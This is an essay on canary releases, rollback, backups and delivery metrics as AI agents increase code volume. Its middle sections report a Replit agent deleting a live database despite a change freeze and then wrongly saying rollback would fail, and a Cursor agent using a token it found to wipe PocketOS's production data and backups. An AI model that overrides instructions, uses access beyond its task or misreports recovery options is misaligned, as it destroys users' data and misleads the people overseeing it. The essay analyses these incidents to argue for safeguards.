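In the 40-minute case, a canary prevents most of the errors. If the shop gets 200 requests a second and sends 10 of them to the canary, the fault causes about 24 extra errors before the shop detects it. Releasing to everyone at once would have caused 480 in the same time. Detection takes much longer in a small shop. If it gets 10 requests a second and sends 5 percent of them to the canary, the new version takes more than 13 hours to receive 24,000 requests. The shop could detect the fault with fewer requests by comparing them with all of the old version's traffic, but it would still wait for hours.

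Rare faults escape because few companies wait long enough to detect them. According to paddo, Vercel releases a change to 5, 10, 25 and then 50 percent of users, waiting six hours at each stage. At 10 requests a second, six hours is 216,000 requests, slightly fewer than the third row of the table requires. Amazon starts with one machine, then one small region, and takes most of a week to release a change everywhere. The longer rollout catches more faults but also delays good changes.

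The arithmetic assumes that the fault shows up as an error. When the invoice page shows one customer another's invoice, the server records a successful request, so the error rate doesn't change however long the shop waits. Showing today's prices on an old invoice or wrongly charging a customer for shipping on a £50 order doesn't raise the error rate either.

The shop could catch the leak by having the server check that every invoice belongs to the customer who is logged in. There should be no mismatches, so a single one is enough to stop the release, without any statistics. This is much more powerful than comparing error rates. But somebody has to know the rule to monitor it, and that person could also have written a test for it. The monitor still helps because it checks every real request, including combinations nobody thought to test.

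Some faults have no such rule. Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code's quality to three changes, including an instruction to the model to be less verbose, which made its code worse. Anthropic's internal tests had shown no problem. The company has promised to roll out such changes gradually, but paddo doubts that showing a change to 5 percent of users for six hours would reveal a problem that users complain about three weeks later.

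Canaries also stop good releases. paddo reports that Stripe, a payments company, deployed its payment software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those deployments, or 18 percent, while keeping reliability above 99.999 percent. Stripe hasn't disclosed how many of the rollbacks were false alarms, but the share could be large. If a canary stops whenever any one of eight independent measures looks worse, and each has a 2.5 percent chance of doing so by luck, it will stop 1 − 0.975⁸, or about 18 percent, of good versions. An unnecessary rollback does much less harm than a payment outage, so Stripe may be right to accept this. But engineers may get used to false alarms and start overriding them.

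The volume of AI-written code also complicates rollback. At 40 minutes each, a service can run 36 canaries a day, one after another. If a company merged 17,000 changes a day into a single service, each canary would contain about 470 of them. The company could still roll back a bad version without knowing which change was at fault, but it would temporarily lose all the other changes too. Finding the faulty change by testing half of the candidates at a time could take nine more canaries, or six hours. Large companies divide their software into many services, so the real numbers are smaller, but the problem grows as they add agents.

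### What nobody can take back

Rollback returns the software to an earlier state, but it doesn't reverse changes the faulty version may already have made elsewhere. If an online shop's software emailed 4,000 customers the wrong total, the shop can only send corrections. If it charged a card twice, the shop can refund one payment, but the customer may already have missed her rent. If it showed one customer another's invoice, the shop can't undo the disclosure. If it wrote a password to a public log, someone may have copied it, so the shop has to replace the password and find out whether anyone used it.

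Mobile apps belong on the list too, because a company can't remove a version from its customers' phones. paddo says this was the original reason for feature flags.

Data is a mixed case, because a good backup can restore it. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software for people who may not be programmers. Fortune (2025) reported that although Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. SaaStr, Lemkin's company, says the agent had already received eleven warnings in capital letters.

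The agent could reach live data during development because the app used a single database for both, which Lemkin's team hadn't realized. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent wrongly said that a rollback would not work, but he restored the data himself. The wrong answer may have been the most dangerous part of the incident, since a less stubborn user would have given up. According to documentation quoted by The Stack, a Replit rollback returns the whole development environment to an earlier point, including edits, database changes and the conversation with the agent. It therefore also removes any good work done after that point.

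Replit then separated development and production databases by default. This addresses the cause better than the freeze did, because it removes the agent's access to the production database instead of relying on the agent to follow an instruction.

A 2026 case is better documented, because both the customer and its hosting company published accounts. PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. On April 24, an agent in the Cursor code editor, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credentials problem during a routine task in a test environment. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one command to Railway, the hosting company. Within nine seconds, the command deleted the production database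 and the backups stored in the same volume.

No monitoring system would have helped in those nine seconds. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, but the rental companies had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding them from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway recovered the data by April 27, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab says the company keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and the data presumably came from those. Railway's website already delayed volume deletions by 48 hours, but the older route that the agent used had no delay, and Railway has since added one.

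Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token, which PocketOS had created to manage web addresses. Crane says that every Railway token had unlimited permissions. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the setup process steered people towards the broadest kind. The disagreement makes little difference for recovery, because PocketOS got its data back from a copy that the agent's token couldn't reach.

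Both agents acted directly on live systems, as Kiro did at Amazon. But a faulty release can delete data just as quickly, for instance through a cleanup script that runs when the new version starts.

### A fault that waited from July to November

On November 12, 2026, Microsoft's email service stopped working for most of its users. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, the disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC until 16:10 the next day and also affected Teams, SharePoint and other services. The cause was an update Microsoft had installed in July.

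In its final report, Microsoft (2026) blames a defect in Windows, in a configuration used by the gateway servers that handle connections to Exchange Online, its email service. The defect made these servers stop responding under heavy load. The load was heavy because maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, traffic from Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North America had reached its busiest hours. Microsoft considers this combination normal and says it would not have caused a disruption without the defect.

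The July update had passed its load tests and run worldwide for more than three months. According to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, the tests missed the defect because they used weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the problem was worse on newer machines with more cores.

As each server failed, an automatic system moved its traffic to the healthy ones, which then failed too. Within two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers had stopped responding. Charles Lamanna, the executive responsible, wrote that Microsoft's usual tools, including rollback and feature flags, couldn't quickly revert a change that was several months old. Engineers had to write an update that returned the faulty part of Windows to its earlier behavior. They began installing it at 7:20 UTC on Friday, 15 hours into the outage, according to Office Watch's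 *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Restarted servers kept failing under the waiting traffic, so the engineers brought them back in batches.

*AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. The case therefore isn't evidence that AI-written code is dangerous, but it is rather discouraging evidence about recovery, because few companies have more experience than Microsoft of rolling out software gradually.

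A canary could not have caught this fault even in three months. The table above applies to versions that fail at a steady rate from the first day, but this one had an extra failure rate of about zero until the load rose. A canary on a few servers would also have missed how each failure overloaded the next server, which happens only when nearly all servers have the defect.

Microsoft could have found the defect before release if it had run the load tests on the machines it actually uses. A careful reader might also have noticed it in the code, though nobody outside Microsoft can judge how likely that was. Recovery is the poorest substitute for checking when faults appear only under rare conditions, as with code that fails on February 29, when a certificate expires, or when the shop's order numbers outgrow the space reserved for them.

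Keeping old versions ready for longer would help only up to a point. After three months, other software has come to depend on the update, and engineers have usually removed the flag and the old code path because unused code causes problems. Companies could keep the old code when they change the few systems that everything else depends on. Exchange Online can't switch away from its gateway, according to Office Watch, so a way to return that gateway to its earlier behavior would probably have been worth the problems of keeping unused code.

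### A recovery plan for the invoice button

Hall (2026) suggests in *AI code quality* that every pull request explain how the team will know after deployment that the change is wrong, and how it will back the change out. For the invoice button, a few lines might be enough. The shop would turn the button off if a single invoice reached the wrong customer, or if more than 0.5 percent of downloads failed for five minutes. Writing these stop conditions down beforehand matters because people who have just released something tend to find reasons to wait longer. The limits have to be strict enough to trigger, unlike Vercel's limit of three times the usual revert rate.

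Somebody also needs the authority to act on them. It makes sense to let any engineer on duty or the product manager turn the button off without asking, but to require a second person's approval to turn it back on. A needless stop means an hour without invoices, while a needless delay could expose more customers' data. Branch protection can delay a revert, because a revert is a pull request and needs an approval that may be hard to get at three in the morning. Bashi AI dealt with emergencies by switching protection off. Using a flag or a version rollback avoids the wait for approval because neither requires a merge.

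Restoring data takes practice. In a drill, the shop loads last night's backup onto a spare server, checks that the orders are complete, and times the process. It then knows how long a restore takes and how much data it would lose. If the backup runs at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes the database at 5 p.m., 15 hours of orders are missing, and the shop has to rebuild them from payment records, as PocketOS did. More frequent backups reduce that loss. Hall would require a recovery rehearsal and a separate authorization for every deployment that alters stored data. That may be too much for adding a column, but it seems right for any deployment that deletes or overwrites data.

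At least one backup has to be in a separate account, out of reach of the agents and any credentials they might find, ideally with a delay before deletions take effect. Crane also wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message. The Replit incident is a reason not to give much weight to an agent's opinion on whether recovery is possible. The shop should keep its own written recovery instructions and test them.

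Finally, the shop needs records that link each change to its effects. Every deployment should list the pull requests it contains, and flag and configuration changes should appear on the same timeline so that engineers don't search the code for a fault caused by a setting. Each request should also record which version handled it. The shop could then find the 412 customers who received a wrong invoice and write to them, instead of having to write to every customer or say nothing.

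The plan should also cover actions the shop can't undo, such as payments and messages. The shop should prepare corrections for these in advance, such as a script that finds and refunds double charges. It should also prevent the most common cause of double charges. Hall describes an agent that makes the code retry a payment that appears to have failed, without giving each payment a unique key. If the first attempt succeeded, the customer pays twice. With a key, the payment company recognizes the second attempt as a repeat.

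### What the delivery figures show

Companies commonly track recovery with two measures from DORA, Google's research program on software delivery. The change failure rate is the share of deployments that need immediate repair, such as a rollback or an urgent fix, and the recovery time is how long that repair takes. Both matter more as agents increase the number of deployments. If a company deploys 100 times a week, 5 percent of the deployments fail and each repair takes an hour, repairs take five hours a week. To stay at five hours with 300 deployments a week, the company has to cut either the failure rate to 1.7 percent or the repair time to 20 minutes.

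Woodruff reports that DORA's 2025 research found that companies using more AI delivered more software, but less stably. This is a correlation, and it reflects the agents of 2025. Faros AI found that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7 percent on teams that used AI heavily, but those teams may have changed in other ways at the same time.

Honeycomb has published a less alarming record. It had about 18.5 incidents a quarter in 2024, 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second. Its pull requests rose to about 2.5 times their earlier number, so incidents grew roughly in line with changes. Honeycomb no longer tries to keep the number of incidents flat and instead wants each one to be easy to contain. It reports no spectacular failure caused by AI, which it credits to flags, limited permissions and barriers between its systems.

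Honeycomb puts the recovery argument into practice and acknowledges its drawbacks. With 2.9 times as many incidents, the average incident must do 65 percent less harm to keep total harm the same, and Honeycomb has no figures showing that it does. Each incident also takes up someone's time. The company reports real strain on the teams that respond and names burnout as a risk, and neither would show up in the usual delivery measures.

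The best support for the argument that rollback and monitoring can make up for missed defects comes from the software company Intercom. Honeycomb reports that Intercom's downtime from faulty code changes fell 35 percent while it deployed twice as often, so downtime per deployment fell by about two thirds. Intercom also reverted far fewer of its AI-written changes than its human-written ones (0.53 against 5.39 percent for backend code), but people may have kept the harder work for themselves. The downtime figure covers everyone's changes, so that division of work is less likely to explain it. However, the figure doesn't show whether Intercom shipped fewer faults or repaired them faster.

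Both DORA measures are easy to misread. If 99 repairs take five minutes each and one takes 24 hours, the median repair time is five minutes and the average is under 20 minutes. A company could truthfully report either figure even if the 24-hour repair was for an outage of its email service. The change failure rate misses faults that take a long time to appear. For example, Microsoft's July update would have counted as a success for more than three months. A company that wants to justify lighter review with these figures should at least list its worst incidents separately and keep updating the figures for old releases.

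### Agents that diagnose and roll back

Agents can read thousands of log lines at any hour without tiring, which gives them an obvious advantage if detection time matters most, but results so far are mixed. Honeycomb says AI has sometimes found the cause of an incident quickly and at other times led engineers to pursue a wrong answer that it had stated confidently. The company says it is too early to tell whether AI's help makes incidents less severe.

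A wrong diagnosis does limited damage if the agent only uses it to stop a release. Stripe's automatic rollbacks don't need a diagnosis, because a fixed rule compares measurements and restores a version that worked an hour ago. An agent could extend rollbacks to problems that no rule covers, for example by noticing that a new kind of complaint began right after a deployment. Letting it write and deploy a repair is much riskier. The repair is new code, written in a hurry by a system that may have misunderstood the fault, and it would reach users with fewer checks than the change that caused the problem.

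Abdelwahab argues that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and can make things worse. Railway sells its own agent for this work, so he has a reason to present it as the careful alternative. The agent's design still seems sensible, because it diagnoses failed deployments and opens pull requests with fixes but holds every destructive operation for a person to review.

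Automatic recovery can also spread a fault, with or without AI. Microsoft's system for moving traffic carried the overload from server to server. Paddo describes how two copies of a program that manages internet addresses interfered with each other at AWS in October 2025. One applied an outdated plan, and the other's cleanup then deleted the record that had just gone live. One major database service was down for almost three hours, and the effects on other services lasted about fourteen hours. Both systems were working as intended in a situation their designers hadn't foreseen. An AI agent might detect the problem and stop, or it might act on a mistaken conclusion across the whole network within seconds.

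Rollback isn't always safe. It can bring back a security hole, so an attacker who can trigger errors on purpose might cause an automatic system to restore a vulnerable version. It can also fail halfway if the database has changed in the meantime. A company can reduce these risks by listing the versions that are safe to return to, limiting how many servers an agent may change at once, and making the agent stop after one attempt.

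The shop could let an agent take easily reversed actions by itself and require it to involve an engineer in the rest. If the agent saw a wrong invoice at three in the morning, it could switch the button off and pause the release, since a false alarm would at worst mean a night without invoices. It would have to wake an engineer before restoring the database, deleting anything, or switching the button back on.
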